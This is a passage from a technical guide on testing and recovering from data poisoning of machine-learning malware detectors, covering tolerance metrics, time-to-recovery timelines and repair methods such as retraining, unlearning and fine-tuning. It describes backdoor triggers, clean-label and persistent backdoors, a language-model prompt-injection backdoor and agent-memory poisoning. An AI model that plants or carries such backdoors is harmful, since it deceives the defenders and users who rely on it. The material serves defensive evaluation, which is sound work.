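A fair comparison gives each model its own threshold, chosen so that all the models wrongly flag the same share of harmless files. That share affects how much malware a model catches, even without poison. Košťál and Jureček cite figures for the original EMBER detector, which caught over 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate below 1%, but only about 93% at a rate below 0.1%. Comparing a clean model at 1% with a poisoned one at 0.1% could therefore show a loss of about five percentage points that the poison didn't cause.

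*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a simple way to set such a threshold. To limit false positives to at most 1%, the researchers ranked 1,140 harmless sessions by score, took the 11th highest score as the threshold and counted only scores above it as alerts. They note that thresholds chosen on the same data as the reported results describe only that data. A tester should therefore set the threshold on one group of trusted harmless files and measure the results on another. The measured rate can differ widely from the target, as when Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.5% with their clean detector but measured 3.2% on the final test files.

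The report should also give the results at the threshold the real pipeline would have used, since customers experience those.

### Damage that overall figures miss

*Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of hardware faults in malware detectors, classifies outcomes in a way that also suits poisoning. It compares each faulty detector with a fault-free one on the same inputs. A large enough fall in recall counts as evasion, and a large enough rise in false positives counts as denial of service. If neither figure changes by more than a small tolerance, the fault is silent. If a poisoning test gives a silent result, the tester has to look at smaller groups of files.

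Malware families are the obvious groups to check. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, argue that testing a few files from each family is enough to expose poisoning aimed at a whole family. That works if detection of the family collapses. If the detection rate only falls from 95% to 80%, the detector still has a one-in-three chance of catching all five files in a five-file test, so smaller losses require more files.

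A model's accuracy can differ between malware families even without poisoning. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) tested an unpoisoned model that assigns malware to 17 families. It correctly identified 99% of the 100 files from one family and 66% of the 100 from another. Assigning malware to families is harder than separating it from harmless software, but testers need a clean baseline for each family in either case. A team that checks 200 families at the usual 5% significance level should expect about ten to look damaged by chance.

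The family labels may be wrong too. *MOTIF* (2021), a malware collection with carefully checked labels, took a majority vote of antivirus engines. The vote named the correct family in only 1,178 of 3,095 cases and a wrong one in 719, with no clear majority in the rest. A tester who relied on such votes could split a damaged family's files across several groups and miss the damage.

*Triggered inputs* need a separate test because a backdoor can hide one file while the detector still catches the rest of its family. Shapira and colleagues designed their attack to do this, but it had to poison about 7.5% of the training set on average to succeed every time. To distinguish the backdoor from plain evasion, the tester should run the same malware with and without the trigger through both the clean and the poisoned model.

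Testing inputs that resemble the trigger also helps. Lelle's trigger cited one document from a numbered series of internet standards. After 50 poisoned examples, citing other documents from that series hid 96% of attacks, while citing other organisations' standards hid only about 17%. Planting one trigger had given the attacker many working ones, and a test with only the original phrase would have missed the others.

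The measurement of *harmless software wrongly flagged* has to include ordinary software in ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory. Its developers first measured false alarms on sessions in which poison was present but the agent had resisted it. On ordinary harmless sessions with 13 language models, the false positive rate was about 41%, because the detector flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending something.

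A false-alarm rate calculated over files also gives a popular web browser the same weight as a tool that one person uses. Ten false alarms among 10,000 harmless files is a rate of only 0.1%, but if one of those ten files is installed on 40,000 machines, the damage is severe. A tester can keep a list of widely used programs and count a false alarm on any of them as a failure.

*Analyst workload* can fall while protection gets worse. Suppose a company scans 10,000 harmless and 100 malicious files a day. With Dolejš and colleagues' clean detector, analysts would receive about 415 alerts, 95 of them real. With the most damaging poison, they would receive 178, 86 of them real. The share of real alerts would rise from 23% to 48%, and the analysts might well welcome the change. The team should therefore track missed malware alongside daily alerts and hours of work.

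### Easy and hard targets

When an attack targets a single file, the choice of file can matter as much as the amount of poison. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with image classifiers in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They tried to make the model mistake each of 100 pictures of planes for each of nine other things, such as a bird or a ship. They ran the attack eight times for each of the 900 combinations, with 1% poison.

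The attack's average success rate was 78.94%, but few targets were close to that average. All eight attempts succeeded in 58.67% of the combinations. In another 17.44%, fewer than 40% of attempts succeeded. The average alone therefore doesn't show that a large group of targets had almost no protection, while a smaller group usually withstood the attack.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets were vulnerable without attacking them. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each model classified a picture correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time against the plane pictures that were classified correctly least often, and 47.28% of the time against those classified correctly most often. The finished model's confidence was a poor predictor of vulnerability. In one comparison, pictures that the model classified with 99.99% confidence were easier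 to attack than pictures it classified with 99.85% confidence.

Some researchers recommend judging an attack by its success against the hardest targets. A defender has more reason to look at the easiest targets, because an attacker with several pieces of malware can use whichever one the poison hides best. A tolerance report should therefore show the full range of results and the share of targets on which the attack always worked.

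It is unclear how much targets in malware detection vary in their vulnerability to poisoning. The prediction method failed on a second image collection with fewer examples per class, where some of the pictures it predicted to be vulnerable were the hardest to attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found only minor differences between groups when the classes in the data overlapped. A team can measure the variation among its own files by attacking a random sample several times each, then testing more files like those that were easiest to hide.

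### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the tester tries an attack 300 times and it never works. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on the attack's success rate is 0.99%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts without a success. Lelle's small model, trained with five poisoned examples, missed none of 60 triggered attacks, so the upper limit is 4.9%.

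Small samples leave much more uncertainty. Lelle also developed a scanner for poisoned models and reported high detection with no false alarms, but had only four clean models to try it on. Lelle had set the scanner's threshold just high enough to clear all four, so the result was not a real test of false alarms. Even if the four models had been independent trials, the true false alarm rate could have been as high as 53%.

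The attempts also have to be independent, and in a poisoning test they often aren't. If a team trains one poisoned model and tests it on 300 triggered files, the 1% limit applies only to that model and files like those. A model trained next month might learn the backdoor even if this one did not. If the team trains five models with different seeds and none learns the backdoor, the chance that another would learn it could still be as high as 45%. Similarly, 300 near-copies of one ransomware file are much closer to one trial than to 300.

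The limit applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. Three hundred failed attacks with one trigger and one malware family put no limit on the success rate of a different trigger or family, or of an attacker who studies why those attacks failed.

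## How is time to recovery measured?

A tolerance curve shows how far a detector's performance falls, but the total damage also depends on how long the drop lasts. Ten extra missed files a day add up to 20 if the team repairs the detector in two days, and to 300 if the repair takes a month. Time to recovery is the time from the start of harm until performance returns to a stated level. Organisations choose different start and end points for this measurement, so one incident can produce very different figures.

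### Where the clock starts and stops

In an example from Apache DevLake's *DORA*, the documentation for a tool that tracks how software teams perform, an update goes live at 10:00 and causes an incident at 10:20, which engineers resolve at 11:00. DevLake counts from the update, which gives a recovery time of 60 minutes. Meta counts from detection, according to *DrP* (2025), which describes the company's system for investigating incidents. If the engineers had detected the problem at 10:50, Meta's method would give ten minutes.

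Measuring recovery time from detection rather than from the start of the failure makes little difference when the failure is obvious, but it can make a very large difference when nothing appears to be broken. In one incident that Paul and Nandy collected, a scheduled job changed how a document-search system indexed its documents but not how it processed queries. The system gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. Recovery time measured from detection would exclude those nine days.

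*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) keeps these periods apart. It measures detection time from the start of the failure to its detection, and recovery time from detection to recovery. Downtime is the number of time steps in which performance is below an acceptable level. Poisoning needs a longer timeline, because the poison enters before it does any harm and may still be in the model after performance recovers. A tester should record six events:

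1. First poison accepted: a poisoned sample enters the training data.
2. First harm: a model in service crosses the stated limit, for example because its recall falls below 90%.
3. Detection: a person or an alarm identifies that something is wrong.
4. Containment: no more poison can reach training.
5. Service restored: performance on the protected machines is back within the limit.
6. Model verified clean: a model trained on vetted data, whose sources and labels the team has checked, passes tests fixed in advance.

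For a backdoor, testers could count harm as starting when the faulty model is deployed or when the first file with the trigger gets past it. Deployment will be easier to use, because they can try files with the trigger on every version of the model.

| Interval | From | To | Likely reason if it is long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent period | First poison accepted | First harm | Infrequent retraining, or poison that builds up slowly |
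| Detection delay | First harm | Detection | Monitoring that misses this kind of damage |
| Containment time | Detection | Containment | No quick way to pause retraining or find the source |
| Restoration time | Containment | Service restored | No usable older model, or slow delivery to customers |
| Verification time | Service restored | Model verified clean | Slow checking of data, retraining or testing |

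The events can also happen in a different order. An alarm on incoming data may go off before any harm occurs. A team may also restore an older model while poisoned data is still arriving. The next scheduled retraining can then bring the harm back, so it makes sense to count the service as restored only if performance stays within the limit for several updates.

After a real attack, investigators have to reconstruct the first two events from surviving records. In a test, the ledger of injected samples identifies the first event, and scoring every saved model on the trusted test set identifies the second. In *On Evaluating Self-Adaptive and Self-Healing Systems using Chaos Engineering*, Naqvi, Malik and colleagues (2022) similarly record a system's state before, during and after each injected fault so they can compare the states.

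### A rollback after 30 days

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipeline retrains every seven days and its day-0 model is clean. Poisoned data first arrives later that day, and the harm begins with the model trained on day 7. The company receives 100 malicious files a day. A clean, up-to-date detector catches 95 of them and the poisoned one catches 85, while the operator's minimum is 90.

On day 30, an analyst notices the problem. The team pauses retraining at once and rolls back to the day-0 model within two hours. By day 33, it has trained a new model on vetted data. It tests this model for a week and puts it into service on day 40.

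| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Service restored | 2 hours |
| First harm | Service restored | 23 days, 2 hours |
| Detection | Model verified clean | 10 days |
| First harm | Model verified clean | 33 days |
| First poison accepted | Model verified clean | 40 days |

The longest of these times is 480 times the shortest, although all five describe the same incident.

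From day 7 to day 30, the poisoned detector misses ten more files a day than a clean one would, or 230 in total. The two-hour rollback adds about one more. The day-0 model was not trained on the past month's malware, so suppose it catches only 93 files a day. Over the ten days until the new model replaces it, it misses another 20, which brings the total to about 250.

The rollback also discards the updates from days 7, 14, 21 and 28, including everything the model had correctly learned from them about new malware. The pause in retraining then skips a fifth update on day 35. Customers don't get that protection back until day 40.

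An instant rollback would have prevented only about one missed file. Finishing verification four days sooner would have prevented eight, and detecting the harm a week sooner would have prevented 70. This team should improve its monitoring first, but it would not learn that from a dashboard that reported a "mean time to recovery" of two hours.

*Exchange Online* (2025) reports that a machine-learning model in Microsoft's email service began marking messages from Gmail accounts as spam on April 25, 2025. Users noticed the same day, but Microsoft did not announce until May 1 that it had gone back to the previous model. Nobody has suggested that poisoning caused this error, but the incident suggests that people notice false alarms sooner than missed malware, because they look for mail that has not arrived.

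### Restored service and a clean model

Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends keeping versions of both the training data and the models, so that a team can restore a "known good" version. But the team first has to establish that the version is good. The US government's Cybersecurity Framework, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *RC — Recover*, recommends that organisations verify backups before using them, verify the systems they restore, and declare the recovery over only when it meets set criteria. Cloudaware's *RC.RP-05* gives the framework's advice to check, before returning a restored system to use, that the team has dealt with the cause of the incident. In a poisoning attack, the cause includes the route by which the bad data arrived.

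Verification needs to be a separate step in the timeline because a repair can fail without any obvious sign. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), a repair removed nearly all of a backdoor at most poisoning levels, but at one level about a quarter of the triggered attacks still succeeded.

A team that has rolled back also has limited time for verification, because the older model falls further behind new malware. One reason, described in *Trident* (2026), is that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners and keep changing them until nothing detects them, so an old model faces malware already adjusted to avoid detection.

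Restoring the model does not correct the verdicts it has already given. In another Microsoft incident, again not reported as poisoning, a model flagged legitimate emails containing Adobe links for 50 hours in April 2025. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft then ran a process called Replay Time Travel on the affected links to undo the remaining effects. Meanwhile, users had uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files to ANY.RUN, a malware analysis service, exposing sensitive data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN made the analyses private, but changing the model could not undo that exposure.

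In the invented example, about 230 missed malicious files may still be on customers' machines when the rollback finishes, so the team has to scan for them again. *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how long customers are affected separately from how long a component takes to restore, because a backlog can remain after the component works again.

A restored model also has to reach the machines it protects. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, warns that closing a repair ticket does not prove that the fix has arrived, and that an average delay can hide the effect of the release schedule. He calculated how much pressure from an adapting attacker a patching process could withstand under different schedules, using hypothetical cases with the same average delay of 30 days. Compared with releasing fixes continuously,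 releasing them every two weeks reduced this capacity by 1.3%, every month by 5.2%, and every two months by 17.4%. His calculations cover software patches, so the percentages do not carry over to detectors. But a team that can send out an emergency model should measure how long that takes separately from its routine weekly updates.

### When every saved model contains poison

The two-hour rollback was possible only because the team still had the day-0 model. If the team had kept only its four latest weekly models, on day 30 it would have had those from days 7, 14, 21 and 28, all trained on poisoned data. Going back to the day-7 model might reduce the harm if less poison had arrived by then, but it would not produce a clean detector.

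If the team deploys the new model untested on day 33, the poisoned detector will have missed 260 extra files. If the team waits until the model is verified on day 40, the number rises to 330. While it waits for the new model, the team could switch off the learned detector and rely on signatures, but it would then miss any malware that only the learned detector catches.

To have the day-0 model on day 30, the team has to keep at least five weekly models. The number it needs depends on how long poison can go unnoticed, and there are no good figures for that. Network intrusions offer a rough comparison. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025. In cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies, the median was 122 days. Covering 122 days would take 18 weekly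 models, and half of those cases went undetected for at least that long.

Kutscher also describes malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Organisations that kept their logs for the usual 90 days could no longer find out how the intruders had got in. Similarly, a team that keeps a poisoned pipeline's old models but deletes the records of where their training data came from can't find out how the poisoned data got in.

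Those records matter because a model from before the first harm may still be poisoned. The poison may have entered several updates earlier, in amounts too small to have a visible effect.

### Recovery without intervention

Some detectors recover by themselves once the poison stops. In the moving-average detector described earlier, each clean value pulls the average θ back towards its normal level of 0. On average, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of 1 − η per value, where η is the learning rate. After n clean values, it is

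θₙ = θ₀(1 − η)ⁿ

The number of values needed to fall from θ₀ to a target θ* is therefore

n = ln(θ*/θ₀) / ln(1 − η)

With 5% hostile values, an attacker could push θ to 0.158. Falling from there to 0.02 takes about 206 clean values at a learning rate of η = 0.01, and about 2,070 at η = 0.001. Lowering the learning rate slows the attack and the recovery equally.

The formula measures recovery in values, so the time it takes depends on traffic. A server that receives 1,000 requests an hour would supply 206 values in about 12 minutes, while one that receives ten a day would need three weeks. Recovery also requires the attack to stop almost completely, because hostile values can hold θ at 0.02 indefinitely even if they make up only about 0.7% of the total.

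With a fixed training window, by contrast, a sample usually counts fully until it leaves the window. If a detector trains on the latest 12 months of data, a file accepted in January still affects the model in December. When poison arrives over several months, the model is free of it only after the last batch leaves the window, although the harm may end earlier if the remaining batches are too small to cause it.

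A short training window clears poisoned data quickly. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), for example, trains the classifier on one time window and tests it on the next, so any poisoned data would drop out of the training set after one period. However, a short window also gives the model less data to learn from.

The effect of a shorter training window on accuracy depends on the data. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) sorted news headlines into 41 categories with models they updated every month. Training on the latest month gave an average accuracy of 54.09%, slightly above the 53.15% from the latest 12 months. But the longer window reduced accuracy for world news from 59.00% to 25.56% and raised it for travel from 52.30% to 62.26%. A security team could make the same comparison for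 each malware family before it shortens its window.

Continued training may remove a backdoor from a neural network, but a tester cannot rely on this. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that later updates can gradually erase a backdoor, but also presents an attack designed to survive them. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats surviving further training and surviving a defence as separate kinds of persistence. To measure the first kind, the tester can let one copy of the poisoned replica continue training on clean data, without intervening, after the injection stops.

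### How old an attack is and how long it lasted

Wang and Feizi also proposed two measures of an attack that use time instead of the number of samples. They divide time into periods, such as weeks, and give each sample a "birth date", the period in which it became available for collection. If data collection ends in period t_end, and the first and last poisoned samples date from t_first and t_last, then

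earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

Earliness is the time from the start of the attack to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the start of the attack to its end. Both add 1 so that the first and last periods are counted. If poison arrives in weeks 1 to 3 and a model is trained on data up to week 4, the earliness is four weeks and the duration is three. For a model trained on data up to week 6, the earliness is six weeks, but the duration is still three. Clean samples that the attacker removed also count as poisoned.

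These measures are useful when nobody can put a sensible limit on the amount of poison. An attacker with a thousand accounts can submit far more files than the defender expected, but cannot backdate their arrival. Wang and Feizi assume that attackers cannot set a file's birth date directly. That is reasonable if the date is the pipeline's own record of when the file arrived, but not if it is stored inside an app, where the app's author can change it. Attackers can still choose when to submit a file. They might also block a clean upload and submit the same file later, which gives it a new date.

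A team can use earliness and duration to connect tolerance with recovery. If a detector tolerates any attack with an earliness of up to six weeks, and the team always finds and removes poison within four weeks, no attack has enough time to work. But the team would have to find the poison in the incoming data, because the detector would not yet have done any harm that could reveal it.

### Runs that never recover

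Some test runs end before anyone detects the poison or restores the detector. The tester then knows only that recovery would have taken longer than the run lasted, a result statisticians call right-censored. Leaving these runs out makes recovery look faster than it is, because runs with slow recoveries are the most likely to end before recovery is complete.

Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, examined this problem in software that watches a stream of data for a change. A common method averages the detection delay only over sequences in which the alarm went off before the data ended. They proved that this underestimates the delay by at least as much as their alternative, which borrows a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. The method estimates the share of runs that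 have not recovered by time t:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all recovery times tⱼ up to t

Here dⱼ is the number of runs that recovered at time tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number of unrecovered runs that the tester was still following just before tⱼ. A plot of S(t) is called a Kaplan–Meier survival curve.

Suppose a team runs ten drills, each planned to last 60 days after the first harm. In six drills, the system recovers, on days 4, 6, 9, 20, 33 and 41. One drill stops on day 15 because the staff are needed elsewhere. In the other three, the system has not recovered by day 60.

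| Day of recovery | Unrecovered runs just before | Estimated share still unrecovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 90% |
| 6 | 9 | 80% |
| 9 | 8 | 70% |
| 20 | 6 | 58% |
| 33 | 5 | 47% |
| 41 | 4 | 35% |

The run that stopped on day 15 counts as unrecovered until then and is left out of the calculation afterwards. The median recovery time is 33 days, the first day on which the estimated share of unrecovered runs is half or less. Averaging only the six runs that recovered would give 18.8 days, and treating the other four as if they had recovered on their last day would give 30.8 days. Both figures are too low.

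The area under the curve up to day 60 is 33.9 days, which is the average time a run spends unrecovered during the first 60 days. This is a lower estimate of the full average, because nobody observed how long the slowest runs would have taken to recover. With only ten drills, all these figures are quite uncertain.

The calculation assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how soon the detector would have recovered. If managers cancel drills because they are going badly, the curve will look too favourable. Recovery dates can also be imprecise. If a detector is tested weekly, fails on day 14 and passes on day 21, it recovered at some point between those tests. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls this interval censoring. The report should give both dates.

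Even when every run recovers, a few slow ones can dominate the mean. Recoveries of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 90 days have a mean of 20 and a median of 3, and neither figure alone shows that one recovery took three months. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to argue that mean recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) instead reports the 50th and 75th percentiles for detection, diagnosis and mitigation separately. The 75th percentile for mitigation rose from about 32 hours in April 2025 to 49 in May, so the slowest quarter of incidents in May took at least 49 hours to mitigate. A team that has run few drills can publish every recovery time.

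### Why the staff should not know the start date

Suppose a team checks its detector against a trusted test set every 28 days. If harm starts at a random time and only this check can reveal it, detection takes 14 days on average and up to 28. In a drill, a team that knows the start date can run the check the next morning and report a detection delay of one day. The drill still tests the rollback, but its detection time doesn't show how long it would take to detect a real attack.

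Under TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for simulated attacks on financial institutions, defenders are tested "without their foreknowledge". Poisoning drills can also be unannounced and start on random dates. The measured delay would be longer than usual if drills always started just after a scheduled check, and shorter if they always started just before one.

Staff may also misremember when they first suspected a problem. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) asks defenders to support their account with evidence such as alerts, log entries and the times they opened incident tickets. In a poisoning drill, the tester also has to decide what counts as detection. An analyst who opens a ticket about odd verdicts on day 12 may not connect them with the training data until day 30, and the report should give both dates.

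A very sensitive alarm can make detection look fast because it goes off so often. Miyagawa and Ebihara therefore pair the average detection delay with the average time until a false alarm, since shortening the delay usually makes false alarms come sooner. Testers can measure the time until a false alarm in the arm of the test that receives no injected samples. If the alarm goes off every five days without any poison, an alarm three days after the injection is weak evidence that the system detected the attack.

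Some published recovery times were not measured in a drill. *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), which proposes a way to protect connected medical devices, gives an average of 2.3 seconds to detect an attack and 4.5 seconds to recover. The researchers calculated the detection time by adding the software's processing times to the length of one window of data. This assumes that the software recognises the attack in the first window. They describe the recovery time as a design target that they have not yet tested.

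## Does removing the poison restore the detector?

Recovery is complete only when the team has a verified clean model, which is harder to produce than it looks on the timeline. Poison affects both the stored training data and the model trained on it, and a repair may clean only one of them.

Rolling back to a clean saved model leaves the poisoned files in the data store, where the next retraining will use them. If the team can find those files, retraining without them cleans both the data and the model.

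### When the team finds only part of the poison

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used image classifiers to measure how much of the poison a team has to find. In one experiment they added a small patch of white pixels to 500 of 50,000 training pictures (1%) and gave all 500 the same wrong label. They revealed a random 10% of the altered pictures to each repair method, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. After each repair, they measured how often the model correctly classified new pictures with the patch.

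Retraining from scratch worked when the researchers revealed all 500 poisoned pictures. It brought no improvement when they revealed less than 80% of them. Even 80% was not enough, because the new model learned the same backdoor from the 100 poisoned pictures that remained.

A tolerance curve can help predict this result, because what counts is how much poison the team misses. In Lelle's experiment with prompt injections, 25 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor and ten did no measurable harm. A team that started with 50 and found half of them would still have a fully working backdoor after retraining. If it found 80%, the backdoor would probably disappear. (This assumes that the missed examples are about as effective as the others, which is not always true.)

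Goel and colleagues also swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in the training set. Here retraining worked steadily better as they revealed more of the wrong labels, presumably because the correct labels on the other half contradicted the wrong ones.

The researchers assumed that the team's list was a random sample of the poison and contained no clean pictures. They did not test an attacker who knew how the team would make the repair.

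### Tracing an error back to the training data

A team may start with no list at all, only a symptom, such as one piece of ransomware that the detector missed. Influence functions estimate how much each training sample contributed to a given verdict. For a training sample z and a misjudged example t, the estimate is

influence = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) describe how the error on each example changes as the model's parameters change, and H is a matrix that corrects for the curvature of the loss. Roughly, the estimate is large when training on z strongly affects the model's error on t.

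On its own, this often fails to find the poison. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024; not the group that studied web requests) improved it by changing the misjudged picture. They blurred it, rotated it or altered its colours, then gave it a random label and recalculated the influence of every training picture. The influence of poisoned pictures fell consistently, while that of clean pictures showed no clear pattern. The team flagged pictures whose influence dropped sharply under nearly all the changes, then retrained the model without them.

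The researchers tried three attacks on each of two image collections, starting each time from a single misjudged picture. Attack success fell below 5% in all six cases, compared with three for the best competing methods. In one case the method flagged all 500 poisoned pictures, but they made up only 13.3% of those flagged, so the team would also have discarded about 3,300 clean ones. Accuracy hardly fell, but a malware vendor might lose more if the discarded files included its only examples of some unusual program.

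The share of the poison that a method finds can be a misleading score. In a clean-label attack on one of the collections, the method found only 19% of the poisoned pictures, yet removing them stopped the attack completely. When the researchers removed the other 81% instead, the attack still succeeded every time. To stop another attack, which spread a faint pattern across the whole picture, they had to remove nearly all the poison.

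The success of a search for poison also depends on where it starts. When the researchers started from a known poisoned training picture in that clean-label attack, they found only 8% of the poison and the attack kept working, although the same approach succeeded on the other collection. In a drill, the tester should therefore give the team a file that the detector misjudged rather than an entry from the ledger of injected samples.

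Li and colleagues tested only pictures. Blurring has no obvious equivalent for a program file, so a security team would have to find its own suitable changes. It would also have to calculate influence across a much larger training set.

### Editing the model instead of retraining it

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Approximate methods do this without retraining from scratch. Researchers developed most of them for privacy requests, where the company knows exactly which data it has to delete.

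One such method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining in the backdoor experiment by Goel and colleagues. It estimates each parameter's importance to the identified poison and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the parameters that are disproportionately important to the poison. It removed the backdoor when only 10% of the altered pictures had been identified, but it failed completely on the swapped labels. The researchers found a few parameters that were extremely important to the backdoor but no comparable group for the swapped labels, whose effect seemed to be spread through the network. On the collection with 500 poisoned pictures, removing the backdoor also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about nine percentage points.

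Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, refined the method and tested it with between one and all of the poisoned samples identified. On average it removed 93.7% of the poison, compared with 83.4% for the original method and 40.7% for retraining. The average loss of accuracy fell from 5.7 to 1.4 points. At most 2% of the training data was poisoned in these tests. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) reports results at higher rates on one of the same image collections. With 10% of the data corrupted, the refined method cut attack success to 1%, but accuracy fell from 95.6% to 18.2%, where random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

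In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a newer method that works with 10% of the corrupted data identified. It uses a gradient, saved at the end of training, that records how the total error depends on each parameter. Subtracting the gradient for the data the team keeps leaves the part due to the data it removes. A team can't use the method unless its pipeline was set up to save the gradient before the attack.

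Unlearning can fail to undo a poisoning attack even when every poisoned sample is known. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, giving them every poisoned sample and a relatively large computing budget. The tests covered attacks on single targets, backdoors and attacks on overall accuracy. No method could undo all the attacks, and the results varied with the task as well as the attack. The researchers concluded that these methods currently offer little benefit over retraining.

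They also devised a check for traces of deleted data. The tester adds a different pattern of random noise ξ, with standard deviation ε, to each of a set of training samples and keeps a record of it. After the repair, the tester calculates g, which describes how the model's error on the original, noise-free sample changes as its features change. The score for each sample is

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

If the model retains nothing of the noise, the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 1,000 samples, an average score of 0.1 would be more than three standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence that the model still depends on the deleted data. The check needs only one training run, while some alternatives need hundreds. It is suited to features that can be changed slightly, so it would not work directly on Android features that are either present or absent.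 Finding that the model still depends on the deleted data also does not prove that any of its verdicts are still wrong.

The best repair depends on the errors in the team's list. Dampening works well when the list omits most of a simple backdoor. But when Li and colleagues applied it to lists containing many clean pictures, it removed the poison but greatly reduced accuracy. Retraining still worked with those lists, as did continuing to train the old model on the remaining data, which took less computation. Neither of these two methods works well when the list misses much of the poison.

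All these editing methods adjust the parameters of neural networks, so they do not apply directly to gradient-boosted trees, which many malware detectors use. A team with a tree-based detector may have to rely on rollback and retraining.

### Fine-tuning a malware detector on clean data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, in this case on a small set of trusted files. It doesn't require a list of poisoned samples, but ordinary fine-tuning often fails because clean files rarely contain the trigger.

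PBP, the repair method by Nguyen and colleagues, is designed to find the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. It trains a second network on the clean files while pushing that network's internal activity to resemble the suspect model's. The parts that change most during this training are the likely carriers. PBP then adds random noise to the suspect model and fine-tunes it on the clean files, reversing the updates to the suspected parts in every other round.

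The researchers' main claim is that clean data equal to 1% of the training set can cut attack success from 100% to almost 0%. This holds for the attack that protects one family of Android malware. The other attack, on Windows files, hides any malware that carries the trigger. PBP reduced that attack's success only to 15–18%, even with clean data equal to 10% of the training set. The ranges in the table cover poisoning rates of 0.5% to 5%.

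| Attack | Clean data | Attack success before repair | After repair | Model never poisoned | Accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, any malware | 10% | 99% | 15–18% | 70% | 99% | 96–97% |
| Android, one family | 10% | 83–100% | 1–13% | 0.01% | 99% | 97% |
| Android, one family | 1% | 83–99% | 1–4% | 0.01% | 99% | 91–96% |

The trigger got 70% of malware past a Windows detector that had never been poisoned, so much of the original 99% was evasion rather than an effect of the poisoning. The repaired detector resisted the trigger better than the clean one did, but this may be partly because it had become more likely to flag any file. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to extra false alarms. In the worst Android case, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. About 90% of the apps were harmless. If all the extra errors were false alarms,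 the detector would have wrongly flagged another 8% of harmless apps, too many for a vendor that allows 1% to release it.

Further training on the same clean files recovered some accuracy without restoring the backdoor. In one Android test, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.2%, while the attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 5.7%.

The clean files also have to be varied. When they included only three malware families, the Android attack still succeeded every time after the repair, but with about 30 families its success rate fell to 0.6%. With only one malicious app for every 100 harmless ones, the rate was 49%. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender can make sure these files are clean, and leave the effect of any poisoned ones to future work. This is a strong assumption for a team that has just trusted misleading labels. However, 1% of the Android training set was only 983 apps, few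 enough for analysts to check individually.

A more recent attack resisted other repairs. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 320 poisoned files, 1% of the training set, to plant a clean-label backdoor in two neural networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. One repair removed the parts of the network that clean files activated least, then fine-tuned the rest on clean data. It lowered attack success only from 95% to 89% on one network and from 22% to 15% on the other. Xin, Zhang and colleagues did not test PBP, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test PBP against poison designed to survive it.

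Attackers can also exploit a repair. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes attacks that make unlearning take more time and computation, and others that plant samples to mask the poison until the defender removes those samples.

### Testing a repair with part of the list hidden

In an injection test, the ledger lists every poisoned sample, but a team responding to a real attack has no such list. If the tester hands over the whole ledger, the test measures only the best case. The tester should repeat the repair with, for example, 10%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the ledger, and plot the remaining harm against the share revealed.

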